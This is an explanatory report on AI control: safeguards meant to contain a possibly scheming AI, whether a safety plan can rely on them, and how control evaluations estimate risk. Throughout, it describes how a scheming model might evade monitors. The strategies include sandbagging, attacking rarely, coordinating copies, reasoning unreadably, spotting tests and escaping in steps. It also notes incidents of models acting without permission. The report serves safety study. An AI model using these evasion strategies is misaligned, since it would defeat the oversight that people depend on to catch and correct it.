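# How Far a Safety Plan for Advanced AI Can Rely on Control Measures

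## What are AI control measures, and what does it mean to rest a safety plan on them?

AI control measures are safeguards meant to prevent unacceptable outcomes even if an AI system is misaligned and is trying to defeat them. A company might limit what the system can reach, monitor what it does, have staff review its riskier actions, and harden the computers it runs on. These measures limit what a system with bad aims can do, but they don't improve its aims.

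The concern starts before a product is released, because developers run their newest systems internally first. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that developing and testing models inside the company becomes riskier as the models become more capable.

Much other safety work is about alignment, which means shaping an AI's motivations so that it does not try to cause such outcomes. In *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, an essay from the nonprofit Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris treated alignment and control as two lines of defence. If a developer has both, a hostile AI causes a catastrophe only if training left it with bad aims and the safeguards then failed to stop it. Greenblatt and Shlegeris thought researchers worried about hostile AI had mostly worked on alignment alone or conflated it with control.

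Greenblatt and Shlegeris want AI companies to treat their own models the way a company that is serious about security treats its employees. Such a company does not rely on every employee being honest, because it cannot make sure of that. It assumes that someone on the staff may be compromised, works out what that person could attempt, and sets up safeguards so that even their best attempt would probably fail. One practical advantage of this approach is that it is easier to find out whether an employee could get the customer database out of the building than whether the employee is loyal.

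The comparison is weaker in one respect, because a firm with a few bad employees can rely on the rest of the staff to notice them, whereas copies of one AI model share their training and may all have the same fault. Redwood Research accepts that scheming AIs would be very powerful together and would try to collude.

"Control" is also used more loosely. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities drafted by Dawn Song, Lan Xue, Luke Ong and colleagues, defines it as monitoring a system after it is created and intervening when needed to make it behave as desired. This definition includes a filter that catches honest mistakes. From here on, this report uses the narrower sense, in which a filter counts as control only if it is meant to stop an AI that is trying to get past it.

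### Scheming, and two levels of capability

The hard case for control is scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues power or other unwanted goals while appearing to cooperate. Unlike an AI that merely makes mistakes, a schemer has a reason to pass whatever test its developers set. It may conceal its aims or sabotage the experiments that would reveal them. Good behaviour under observation is therefore weak evidence that a model isn't scheming. When Greenblatt and Shlegeris wrote, they knew of no technique that could show whether a capable model was scheming. They would confidently rule out scheming only in models too weak to do it.

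The debate about control concerns AI between two levels of capability, early transformative AI and superintelligence. Early transformative AI is the first AI that can greatly reduce the risk from its successors, for instance by speeding up safety research. Redwood Research has in mind a speed-up of perhaps thirty times. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Greenblatt and Shlegeris claim that control is achievable for early transformative AI, but say it will not work for arbitrarily powerful systems.

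### The kinds of measure, and what they act on

Greenblatt and Shlegeris group control techniques into four broad kinds. Human oversight uses people's limited time to check whether particular actions are subtly dangerous. Automated monitoring is fast and cheap, and it flags suspicious actions for closer review before they go ahead. Restrictions limit what the AI can access, know or do, while reducing its usefulness as little as possible. Security hardening makes the surrounding systems harder to subvert.

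These measures work together. People cannot review everything, so they need monitoring to select what they look at. Where review is unreliable, a developer can rely on restrictions instead, or keep its most powerful AI out of that kind of work.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, draws a parallel distinction from the AI's side. An AI that might turn against its developers faces a choice between its best rogue option and its best cooperative one. Its choice depends on what it wants, which motivation control shapes, and on the options available to it, which option control shapes. His example is an employee considering whether to steal from her company through its payment system. Her decision depends partly on how much she wants the money and how she feels about theft, and partly on her chance of success, what happens if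 she fails, and how good her job is if she stays honest.

Carlsmith's later essay *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* divides the options further. They depend on the AI's capabilities and its environment, so a developer can act on either. Within the environment, he separates oversight from everything else. Oversight has to notice a problem and respond in time, while the other measures work whether or not anyone is watching, though only against actions the developer foresaw. Option control also includes attempts to make cooperation more attractive, which control as defined here does not.

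The Redwood standard is demanding because it requires safety even if the AI has the worst motivations. Carlsmith places this at one extreme of option control. At the other extreme is an AI so well motivated that anyone could trust it with any amount of power. He thinks the field has focused on these extremes and neglected the combinations of control and motivation between them, which produce most ordinary social order. Societies reduce crime by making it difficult and unlikely to succeed, and by teaching children that it is wrong. Similarly, an AI may cooperate if it has mild misgivings about deception and little chance of getting away with it, even though neither would be enough alone.

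An AI system's misgivings may affect how it behaves, but they are less help to someone who has to show in advance that the system is safe, because they are difficult to measure and a scheming system would fake them. The worst-case standard therefore leaves them out, which may make a system look more dangerous than it is.

### Load-bearing measures

Any plan for advanced AI includes a claim that the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer may present that claim as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers became interested in them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). The developer might argue that the AI is too weak to scheme, or that it could do no serious harm even without safeguards. The safety case rests on control only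 if the developer argues that safeguards would stop the AI from doing serious harm.

A measure is load-bearing if the plan could not claim that risk is acceptable without it. A plan can include a measure without depending on it. For example, a company can monitor every AI on its network but base its claim of acceptable risk on having trained them well.

A developer's actions can reveal more than its documents about which safeguards it depends on. In the same August 2026 statement, OpenAI named monitoring, alignment and containment as its safeguards and reported that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. A developer that stops work until a safeguard is ready is treating that safeguard as essential, at least for the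 moment.

Control can carry three different weights in a plan.

Control can be an extra layer in a safety plan. The developer has good reasons, independent of control, to think the AI is safe, and adds control measures in case those reasons are mistaken. If the measures turned out to be worthless, the plan would be worse, but its central claim, that the AI is safe, would still have the same support.

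Control can be the main protection for a limited period. The developer cannot show that the AI is aligned, or even knows that it is not, but uses it anyway because the control measures should hold until something better replaces them. Greenblatt and Shlegeris would much rather companies had both alignment and control. But they allow that a company might be right to deploy a model it knew to be catastrophically misaligned, relying on control alone, if holding back were itself very dangerous.

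Control can also be the main barrier indefinitely, with no plan to replace it even as AI keeps improving. None of the advocates cited here defends this. Phuong, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe control as a second layer of defence in *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026). They deny that it is an "all-encompassing or permanent safety strategy" and expect it to become infeasible for vastly superintelligent AI. Carlsmith finds option control most promising for systems short of superintelligence, and thinks a mature science of motivation control will probably be needed by the time superintelligence arrives.

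The serious disagreement is over whether control can be the main barrier for a while, and for how long. It is easy to argue for control as an extra layer, but those arguments don't show that it can be the main barrier. A second lock on a door is worth having even if it is poor, but it doesn't justify removing the first. Greenblatt and Shlegeris warn that people often call a system "aligned" when they mean that its whole set-up is safe. If that safety comes from control, it lasts only as long as people stay vigilant, and calling the system "aligned" encourages them to relax.

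### A formula for the risk

A simple formula keeps the parts of the argument separate:

risk = p × f + r

Here p is the chance that the AI is scheming, f is the chance that, if it is, control fails and the AI causes a catastrophe, and r is the chance of catastrophe by any other route. All three refer to a particular AI over a particular period. Because f is conditional on scheming, multiplying it by p does not assume that scheming and control failure are independent. The formula treats the routes as mutually exclusive, so adding their probabilities does not count any catastrophe twice.

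Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.2 and r is 0.05. Without control measures, f = 1, on the pessimistic assumption that an unhindered schemer always succeeds.

| Quality of control | f | Risk from scheming (p × f) | Other risk (r) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| Good | 0.1 | 2% | 5% | 7% |
| Very good | 0.01 | 0.2% | 5% | 5.2% |
| Perfect | 0 | 0% | 5% | 5% |

Going from no control to good control removes 18 percentage points of risk. Making control ten times better again removes another 1.8, and perfecting it removes the last 0.2. No improvement in control can bring the total below 5%, because control does not reduce r. In this example the two terms are equal when f is 0.25. Once control is better than that, most of the remaining risk is risk that control cannot reduce.

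The same arithmetic gives a test for whether control is load-bearing. Suppose a developer will accept a total risk of 10%, a figure chosen for convenience. With p at 0.2, the plan passes with good control (7%) and fails without it (25%), so control is load-bearing. If strong new evidence of alignment lowers p to 0.02, the total without control is 7%. The plan then passes on alignment alone, and the same safeguards become an extra layer. If the developer would accept only 4%, no amount of control is enough, and the plan has to reduce r.

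The two lines of defence also affect each other's value. With no control, halving p from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts the total from 25% to 15%, but with good control it cuts the total only from 7% to 6%. Good control therefore makes it less urgent to prevent scheming in this particular AI, which is what people mean when they say control buys time. It doesn't make prevention less urgent for the next AI, against which the same safeguards may be much weaker. The total has to be recalculated for each generation, and f will tend to rise as AIs become more capable.

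### Where the objections strike

Some critics think f is larger than defenders of control claim. Estimates of f come from control evaluations, which test how often an AI could defeat a set of safety measures if it tried, and these can miss attacks that a real schemer would find. If an evaluation put the chance of catastrophe, given scheming, below 1%, Greenblatt and Shlegeris themselves would guess that the true figure was more like 5% to 20%. With the invented p and r, that raises a reported total of about 5.2% to between 6% and 9%. Doubts about the companies are also doubts about f, since a safeguard that staff switch off to meet a deadline has an f of 1 while it is off.

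A second objection grants that f is low but holds that r is most of the risk. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, John Wentworth says he thinks other failures are far more probable than scheming by early transformative AI. One of them is slop, AI work that looks sound but is wrong, without any intent to deceive. A safety team that trusted such work could build a dangerous superintelligence while believing it was safe. Another candidate for r is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over society as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, without any sudden takeover. AI influence on people can add to both terms, since an AI that wins over the staff who oversee it raises f, and one that reshapes institutions without scheming raises r.

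The third objection is that control raises later risk. Jan Kulveit argues in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* that control may prevent warning shots, which are visible failures, short of catastrophe, that could move people to act. If he is right, lowering f now raises r later. In the worked example, good control lowers risk by 18 percentage points, so it would do more harm than good if the lost warnings raised r from 5% to more than 23%.

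## Why do advocates think control can carry weight for a limited time?

Redwood Research has made the most developed case for relying on control. The case has six premises, and most of them are empirical claims that could turn out to be false.

| Premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| A scheming AI causes a catastrophe only if alignment and control both fail | True almost by definition |
| Testers can measure what an AI is able to do more reliably than what it wants | Partly conceptual, partly empirical |
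| Developers can build good enough control without a research breakthrough | Empirical |
| Some AIs will be very useful and very dangerous while people can still control them | Empirical forecast |
| Catching an AI in the act counts as success | Empirical, about how people will react |
| The time gained is long enough to solve later problems | Empirical forecast |

Greenblatt and Shlegeris infer from the first premise that control deserves at least about as much investment as alignment. The premise doesn't imply anything about how often control will hold, and alignment and control can fail together. Many of the methods they propose use an older, weaker model to watch a newer one, on the assumption that the older model is too weak to scheme. If the two models were secretly cooperating, the older model's misalignment would also cause control to fail. Greenblatt and Shlegeris say they would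 be much more pessimistic in that case.

### Testing abilities instead of motives

In the 2024 AXRP podcast interview *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt*, host Daniel Filan suggested that control researchers ask questions like whether somebody can break through a wall, while alignment researchers have to ask how a neural network encodes desires. Shlegeris thought that was a good way of putting it.

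One of Redwood's examples shows why motives are hard to test. Suppose researchers want to know whether honesty training works on a dishonest model. They train a model to misbehave in certain situations, give it honesty training on other questions, and ask it about the misbehaviour. A confession would suggest that the training worked, but a model that was scheming from the start also has a reason to confess, because the researchers would then trust a method that doesn't work on it.

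A control evaluation tests whether an AI could cause an unacceptable outcome, whatever its goals. A red team, a group playing the attacker, looks for ways the AI could do this and trains it to carry them out. The testers then estimate how often it would succeed. Greenblatt and Shlegeris would not count a safeguard if a red team could build a model that evades it, even if the safeguard might work on the company's actual model. This excludes most methods that try to read a model's intentions from its internal workings.

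A control evaluation is reliable only if the red team is at least as good at finding attacks as the AI. Greenblatt and Shlegeris expect it to be, for early transformative AI, because the team has months to think, knows the safeguards and can try again when an attack fails. The AI may have to plan quickly, with little information, and may get only one attempt. Part of the red team's advantage depends on AIs doing their long chains of reasoning in readable text, as the models of 2024 did, so that a monitor could notice a plot. If later models reason at length in a form people can't read, they could out-plan the red team without anyone noticing. Greenblatt and Shlegeris think control could still work with a fair amount of unreadable reasoning, but they call such reasoning one of the main reasons early transformative AI might be uncontrollable. A later essay, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from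 sketching a control safety case*, also warns that control evaluations involve many judgement calls and don't mechanically produce a reliable bound on risk.

### Existing techniques, at a price

Greenblatt and Shlegeris limit themselves to existing techniques because developers may need protection soon. They know of no research direction that is overwhelmingly likely to make control unnecessary, and they think the candidate directions might not succeed even in ten years.

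Greenblatt and Shlegeris argue that existing techniques could be enough mostly by analogy with computer security. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase holds huge sums that many people would like to steal, and its security teams protect the money by constantly looking for weaknesses in their own defenses. An AI developer would have one advantage, because a thief who fails can come back under another name, whereas an AI that fails visibly may not get another chance. Greenblatt and Shlegeris still think the AI developer's problem is probably harder overall.

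Advocates imagine that control might take 10% of a company's resources by the time AI has doubled the company's speed of work. They offered this as a rough guess when GPT-4 was the leading model, and said it would be hard to make a better estimate until companies had seriously tried control. They also expect a company would have to treat control as a core priority, because a scheming AI could easily defeat naive measures such as asking it whether its own actions are safe.

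### The window

The most important premise is that AI will become very dangerous before it becomes uncontrollable. Greenblatt and Shlegeris call an AI very dangerous if it could cause an existential catastrophe with nothing in place to stop it, and uncontrollable if no feasible set of safeguards would contain it. They expect early transformative AI to be very dangerous but not yet uncontrollable, so control can carry weight until uncontrollable AI arrives.

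Advocates first argue that early transformative AI will be dangerous, because the skills it needs to speed up research greatly are roughly those it would need to survive on its own and gather power. These skills include planning, writing software, communicating and understanding its own situation. If advocates are wrong about this, the danger is lower than they think, and a developer could safely use the AI without controlling it.

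It is harder to show that such an AI would still be controllable. Many superhuman skills, such as playing Go, pose no threat, but Greenblatt and Shlegeris worry about hacking, persuasion, and the manipulation of scientific results or conceptual arguments. They think control would probably fail against an AI that was "qualitatively wildly superhuman" at one of these, meaning that it could do things that a team of people with good tools and months to work could not do or could not understand. The tests of control might also fail, because the red team couldn't measure the AI's capabilities.

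Advocates think early transformative AI probably won't be far better at hacking or persuasion than at other work. The most valuable uses don't require developers to train an AI specially in either skill. Language models' strengths and weaknesses have also looked broadly similar to people's across large areas of work, though Greenblatt and Shlegeris admit they have only a few data points.

Hacking is the most important skill to track, because developers can rely on control for less time if hacking ability advances faster than the abilities that make AI useful for safety research. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about Anthropic's assessment of its own models, offensive cyber ability accounted for more of the changes in that assessment than anything else, although Anthropic's policy has no separate threat category for it. This doesn't refute the premise,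 because a model can be a very good hacker without being wildly superhuman.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris are optimistic about controlling AIs without such skills because they have thought through many cases. Every safeguard they have considered would fail under some conditions, but they think it would be very hard for an AI to get past all of them together. The AI would often be unsure whether an opportunity was real or a test, which other AIs would help it, and what the developer had changed since it last acted. This is an informed judgement, not a measurement, and they say it is hard to justify briefly.

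### What happens once an AI is caught

Greenblatt and Shlegeris ask only that control stop a scheming AI from causing a catastrophe before someone catches it, which is much easier than holding it back forever. They argue that once the AI is caught, everyone can see there is a serious problem, and the developer is far more likely to shut the system down until there is a credible solution.

The meaning of a test result depends on how the developer would respond to catching the AI. Suppose testers catch an AI in nine of ten simulated trials and it succeeds in the other. A tester who counts each catch as a success will report a failure rate of 10%, which is the right figure if the developer stops after the first detection. If the developer instead makes a small repair and carries on, the AI may get several more attempts. With five independent attempts at the same odds, its chance of succeeding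 at least once is about 41%. A control evaluation can't establish whether the developer would stop.

### How much time is enough

To explain how the time could be used, Greenblatt and Shlegeris borrow a list from Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk. The list includes alignment research, finding and fixing security holes, detecting rogue AIs and enforcing agreements about AI development.

They also argue that developers have little reason to hurry on to far more powerful AI. Suppose it takes s years to set up the safety measures, the remaining safety research would take R years without AI, and AI speeds up research k times. Then

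time needed = s + R / k

In one example, the research would take thirty years without any speedup, and setting up the safety measures takes three months however fast the AI is. An AI that speeds up research 30 times finishes the whole job in fifteen months. An AI that speeds it up 3,000 times finishes the research in under four days, but the setup still takes three months. The second AI is a hundred times faster but saves only about a year, and it might be much more dangerous.

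The schedule in this example is tight. Greenblatt and Shlegeris think that if companies develop AI as fast as possible, the first uncontrollable AI may come only six months or a year after the first AI that is both useful and controllable, which is less than the fifteen months in their example. They expect the leading companies to have one to three years before other developers create serious risk, which would be enough in most cases. But if AI makes research only ten times faster, the work would take three and a quarter years.

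The argument therefore depends on the leading companies holding off on building uncontrollable AI even when they could build it. Greenblatt and Shlegeris accept this and think companies could plausibly wait several years. They hope AI will help lengthen the delay, for instance by producing clear evidence of risk or making rules easier to enforce.

### What the advocates concede

Control depends on using humans and weaker AIs, which people already trust, to check the strongest AI. As the gap in ability widens, both the safeguards and the tests stop working. Greenblatt and Shlegeris expect that wildly superintelligent AI can't be made safe without alignment, or some other method that relies on more than the AI's inability to do harm. They want companies to apply control measures to every model that might be capable of scheming, including those used only internally, until they have an extremely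 solid argument that the model is aligned. They would also delay building superintelligence, possibly for decades.

In the discussion below *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Shlegeris wrote that control "isn't a complete game plan and doesn't claim to be". He sees it as a practical way to make the situation safer. Wentworth's objection was about which dangers control addresses, but other critics questioned what developers would do with the time gained. A company can use a controlled AI to build superintelligence as easily as to study safety, so both might speed up, leaving safety research no nearer to finishing first. One critic wanted the advocates to say plainly that their strategy also needs a pause on superintelligence. A defender replied that the same objection applies to anything that gives developers more options at that stage, but added that this didn't make the objection wrong.

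Another defender described an exit plan in which developers would aim for AIs that are trustworthy and capable enough to replace everyone working on safety, but not superintelligent. People would have to align only those AIs and could leave the harder problem of aligning superintelligence to them. Developers would still need a way to tell whether the AIs were trustworthy, which control doesn't provide.

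### Control by ordinary institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can stay in control for much longer. They use "control" broadly, to mean everything organisations do to stay in charge of a technology, including preventing accidents.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that AI must therefore gain power, meaning the ability to change its surroundings. They argue that people and organisations decide what a system may do and can withhold access however capable it becomes. They think people who fear superintelligence give up too early on limiting AI's power and then have to depend on alignment.

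Advocates are hopeful partly because organisations adopt important technologies slowly. Factories took nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station to get large productivity gains from electricity, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Organisations are slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for predicting sepsis did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, and such failures give hospitals a reason to be careful.

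They also expect that people will be able to keep up with AI if they use it themselves. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, control doesn't require people to outwit something much smarter than they are. It can use ordinary methods from engineering and computer security, such as audits, limited access, automatic shut-offs and reversible actions. They have little faith in requiring human approval for every decision, because either people end up approving decisions without scrutiny or the system loses out to faster, less safe alternatives.

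Finally, they think markets and regulators will often reward control. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and did well, Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They concede that social media was different, because it is much harder to show that a platform caused a particular harm.

Much of this argument concerns AI spreading through the economy, but the control debate is largely about what happens inside AI companies, where new models spread quickly. In its February 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it was using the model heavily for coding, generating data and other work in which it acts on its own.

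Narayanan and Kapoor also expect an AI to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. This would expose an AI that misreads its instructions, but a scheming AI would behave well until it had the access it wanted. They regard deception as an engineering problem that AI will help to solve. That may be right, but the Redwood argument addresses the case where nobody has solved it yet. They also reject the idea of a sudden leap in AI's power and leave military AI out of their analysis. Their case for lasting control is therefore strong only if AI doesn't become far more capable than people who have AI to help them.

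### Limiting access and knowledge

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that governments and companies should restrict what AI systems can do and know, rather than how intelligent they are. The argument starts from a formula for an AI's competence, meaning its ability to affect the world:

competence = IKC + KC + C

I is intelligence, K is relevant knowledge, and C is what the AI can do with its permissions, tools and physical access. Each runs from 0 to 1. Luuk calls C "control", but it is control held by the AI, so "access" is clearer here. Intelligence has an effect only if the AI also has knowledge and access. Knowledge has an effect only with access, but access can do damage without intelligence or knowledge.

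Suppose intelligence (I) is 1, K is 0.5 and access (C) is 0.4. Competence is then 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.8. Halving intelligence reduces it to 0.7, and halving access reduces it to 0.4. Access matters more because C appears in every term, so the conclusion follows from how Luuk wrote the formula. Luuk defends the formula with historical examples, such as rulers of ordinary ability who did enormous harm because they commanded a state.

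Luuk also ran a simulation in which agents improve by testing ideas. A more intelligent agent is better at choosing which idea to test, but its intelligence doesn't shorten the tests. If an agent's intelligence is β and a fraction r of the available ideas are good, its chance of choosing a good one is β + (1 − β)r. When good ideas are very rare, an agent with β = 0.9 finds them about nine times as fast as one with β = 0.1. When one idea in ten is good, the more intelligent agent is less than five times as fast. In a digital setting, making agents wait for authorisation at certain points cut the more intelligent agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because waiting took up more of its total time. The simulated agents always waited, whereas a scheming AI might look for a way to avoid the authorisation points. Luuk presents the simulation as an illustration rather than a model of real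 systems.

Luuk concedes that control can fail in a rapid takeoff, in which AI gains decisive power within days or weeks. Physical experiments would slow an AI down, but in digital work it can test ideas at the speed of a computer. Limits on access and knowledge cannot stop an AI that gets past them before anyone responds and then acts at once. If every complex system has a flaw that a superintelligent AI would find, Luuk accepts that control is "ultimately futile" and only alignment is left. Luuk doesn't think this follows from superintelligence alone, because the AI would also need the information and access to exploit the flaw in time. Luuk proposes requiring physical steps, such as keys or approval by several people, before the most serious actions. An AI that does research inside an AI company works mostly in software, so this concession applies to much of the work for which Redwood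 wants to use control.

### How much the developers rely on control

In their general statements, developers describe control as one layer among several. Google DeepMind treats it as a second layer, behind alignment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) describes a set of defences that would all have to fail before a safety incident could occur. Some are part of the model's training, and others, such as monitoring and information security, surround it. OpenAI also wants people to be able to step in and disable AI systems even if those systems can copy themselves or change their objectives. It names secure containment and fail-safes as ways to ensure this. If a model is too risky for general release, OpenAI may limit it to trusted users or release its outputs instead of the model itself.

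The companies seem to have relied more on control since then. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that it had paused internal use of a new model after several incidents. It rebuilt the safeguards around layered defences and monitoring of the model's work over long tasks. It also trained the model to be less likely to act without permission, so we can't tell from the pause which change OpenAI thought it needed most.

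Anthropic's risk reports rely on control measures in a less obvious way. In the report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it did not believe the model had dangerous goals, or that it could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence. It listed monitoring and security controls as mitigations, along with audits of the model's alignment. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the central claim by August 2026 was that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic then treats the lack of observed misbehaviour as evidence that certain kinds of misalignment are absent.

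In this argument, monitoring may stop a scheming AI, which lowers f in the earlier formula, and the good behaviour it records is a reason to think p is low. If a model could evade the monitoring, f would be higher than Anthropic believed and the evidence for a low p would be much weaker. A safety case that appears to rest on alignment can therefore still depend on monitoring.

It therefore matters how thoroughly the monitoring has been tested. In April 2026 Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview to make clear that the red team had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not all of it. In August the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

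That month, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic blamed recent incidents on a failure of operational security and two problems with its models' alignment. So by its own account, both lines of defence had failed together, though without a catastrophe. Anthropic has since described its work on training out such behaviour as "unsettled science" and said that alignment and security both need to mature faster than AI capabilities advance.

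## How would anyone know that control is working, and at what level of capability does that knowledge run out?

A plan that relies on control needs an estimate of f, the chance that a scheming AI would defeat the safeguards and cause a catastrophe. Developers can't get this figure from a model's good record, so they have to stage the attack themselves and estimate how often it would succeed.

### Staging the attack

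Control evaluations extend an older test, the dangerous capability evaluation, which checks whether a model can do something harmful, such as copying itself onto other computers and surviving there. If it can't, the developer has a simple argument that the model is safe. If it can, a control evaluation estimates whether it could still do so with safeguards in place. Redwood Research treats the older test as a special case of a control evaluation in which the developer has no safeguards.

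The developer first decides which of its models might be scheming and treats those as untrusted. The red team then trains an untrusted model to attack, but gives it only a general plan, perhaps no longer than 4,000 words, so the model still has difficult work to do. The tests can be fairly safe, because testers can often use harmless tasks in place of harmful ones, and the developer never deploys the version trained to attack.

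Redwood's first experiment of this kind used a simple programming task. The red team's system wrote programs with hidden flaws, and human reviewers could check at most 2% of the programs. Some flaws got past every safeguard. In Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*, Shlegeris explains that the researchers measured how often flawed programs got through, treated that rate as a cautious estimate of the risk, and tried to lower it by improving the safeguards, rather than concluding that control had failed completely.

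An attack that works reveals a hole in the safeguards whatever the red team's skill, but a failure to find one is informative only if the team is at least as good at attacking as the AI. *AI Control Safety Cases*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, sketches a safety case that includes explicit claims that the red team is this good and that the developer can cautiously extrapolate from a trial deployment to the real one. The measured success rate doesn't establish either claim, so the developer has to argue for both separately.

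Carlsmith points out that the test setting also has to resemble the real one in every respect that affects security, and that testers may not know which respects those are. A realistic copy of an AI company would be expensive to build. Testing the real system avoids both problems but may be dangerous. Sometimes testers can avoid the danger by splitting an attack into steps. If an escape would take five steps, the red team can try each one separately, without ever being in a position to complete the escape. Even then, a red team as capable as the AI might miss a route that the AI would find.

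### Why evaluators assume the worst

In the nineteenth century, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher system should be secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The mathematician Claude Shannon shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Designers who follow this rule don't have to guess what an enemy has found out.

Control evaluators take a similar approach. Shlegeris writes that he and his colleagues usually assume the AI is always trying to defeat the safeguards and knows which ones are in use. They also assume that it can plan without leaving any readable trace, that all its copies can follow one coordinated strategy, and that it can choose to attack very rarely, for example at one opportunity in 10,000.

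Control evaluations measure which plans the AI can carry out, rather than taking for granted that it can carry out any plan it likes. The red team may study the kind of work the model will be given and practise against the monitoring, but it doesn't see the particular cases in the test, so the model has to adapt the team's plan to those cases itself. Shlegeris prefers the control standard to the stricter view that nobody should build or deploy a very capable AI that might be dangerously misaligned, because he thinks control is much more achievable in the political situation he expects.

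One reason to assume the worst is that the assumptions may be true. A model may have read about its developer's safeguards in its training data, or may need to know the company's systems to do its job, as an employee would. Shlegeris thinks a very bright person who knows mathematics and game theory could often take less than an hour to find a near-optimal strategy against the expected safeguards. An AI might be able to do the same without showing its reasoning.

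Worst-case assumptions would be hard to disprove. A developer might argue that its model is too disorganised to coordinate with its copies, but nobody has a good test for that. If developers could rely on such arguments, they could run many weak tests and pick the reassuring results, deliberately or by accident. Worst-case assumptions make that kind of selection harder, and they would give a regulator a clearer procedure to require.

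This caution gives too little credit to measures that would probably work against a real AI. For example, having one copy of a model check another may work well if the copies can't or won't coordinate secretly, but the evaluation assumes that they can and will. The evaluation also gives no credit to methods that look for signs of bad intent inside a model. Greenblatt and Shlegeris therefore distinguish between the control that a developer can measure and the safety that the developer has in practice, which may be greater.

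Sometimes the assumptions are unrealistic. In one project the researchers needed graphics processors to calculate the AI's best rate of attack, and Shlegeris admits that no AI could do that calculation unaided. The comparison with cryptography isn't exact, because a developer may be able to control what its AI learns much better than a government can control what its enemies learn. He now thinks that about half of control research should make these assumptions. He is less enthusiastic than he was, mainly because he doubts that companies will produce the clear safety cases that the assumptions were meant to support.

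### Trust and hidden ability

Worst-case assumptions don't settle which models to trust. If the weaker model that watches a stronger one is also scheming, the measured failure rate could be far below the true rate. Shlegeris calls this decision very messy and suspects that the idea of a trusted model may not be robust enough to use by the time control matters.

Ideally, a developer would assign a probability to each capability level above which models might be scheming. For example, it might assign one probability to every model stronger than GPT-5 scheming, and another to only models stronger than GPT-6 doing so. Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest this but don't know a principled way to choose the probabilities, so they fall back on assuming that every model that could plausibly be scheming is doing so.

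The testers also have to measure the model's capabilities, and a scheming model may deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. The usual response is to train the model on the task, with good examples and rewards for success, until holding back becomes difficult. But this training may teach the model something it couldn't do before, and then the test overstates the danger. Shlegeris recommends using a wide range of tasks, so that the model can't succeed by memorising a few patterns, and keeping the training tasks separate from the test tasks.

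This can work for a skill such as hiding a flaw in a program, because there are many different programs to test it on. It works much less well for a model's ability to coordinate with other copies of itself without communicating. Training could greatly improve that ability, so evaluators wouldn't know how well the model could have coordinated beforehand. Shlegeris doesn't expect anyone to be very confident about such abilities. Without a research advance, evaluators would have to guess from the model's general capabilities.

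Rare attacks are also hard to test for. Suppose an AI attacks at one opportunity in 10,000. Over a million real opportunities, it would attack about 100 times. Testers who staged 1,000 fake opportunities would have only about a 10% chance of catching it, but with 50,000 the chance would be over 99%. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Shlegeris described the ability to run so many tests as an advantage AI developers have over companies trying to catch human spies. A developer can put an AI through roughly the equivalent of a thousand years of sting operations, which nobody could do to an employee, and one catch is evidence against every copy of the model.

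This advantage depends on the AI being unable to tell fake opportunities from real ones. If it can, it will behave well in all 50,000 trials, and staging more won't help.

### What a measured risk of 1% is worth

If the measured risk is below 1%, assuming the model is scheming, Greenblatt and Shlegeris would raise the estimate to something like 5% to 20%, because the evaluation itself might have failed.

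The size of this correction is easier to judge if we separate the measured risk from the chance that the evaluation is wrong. Let m be the measured risk and q the chance that the evaluation missed something decisive. If we assume, pessimistically, that a scheming AI always succeeds when the evaluation is wrong, then

f = (1 − q) × m + q

With m at 1%, f is 5% when q is about 4%, and 20% when q is about 19%. On this reading, the correction means there is a chance of about 4% to 19% that the evaluation has missed something decisive, which doesn't seem excessive for a test that depends on a guess about which models to trust.

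It also means that a better test result may add very little safety. If q is 10% and the developer improves its safeguards enough to cut m from 1% to 0.1%, f falls only from 10.9% to 10.1%. By then, the developer would gain more from checking the evaluation than from improving its score.

The next table applies the earlier risk formula to both figures, using the same invented values of a 20% chance of scheming and a 5% risk from other causes.

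| Estimate of f | f | Risk from scheming (p × f) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 1% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Corrected, low end | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| Corrected, high end | 20% | 4% | 9% |

The total rises by less than four percentage points, because other causes account for much of it. But the risk from scheming is five to twenty times the evaluation's estimate. A developer with a 1% limit on that risk would pass easily on the measured figure, only just pass at the low end of the correction, and fail at the high end.

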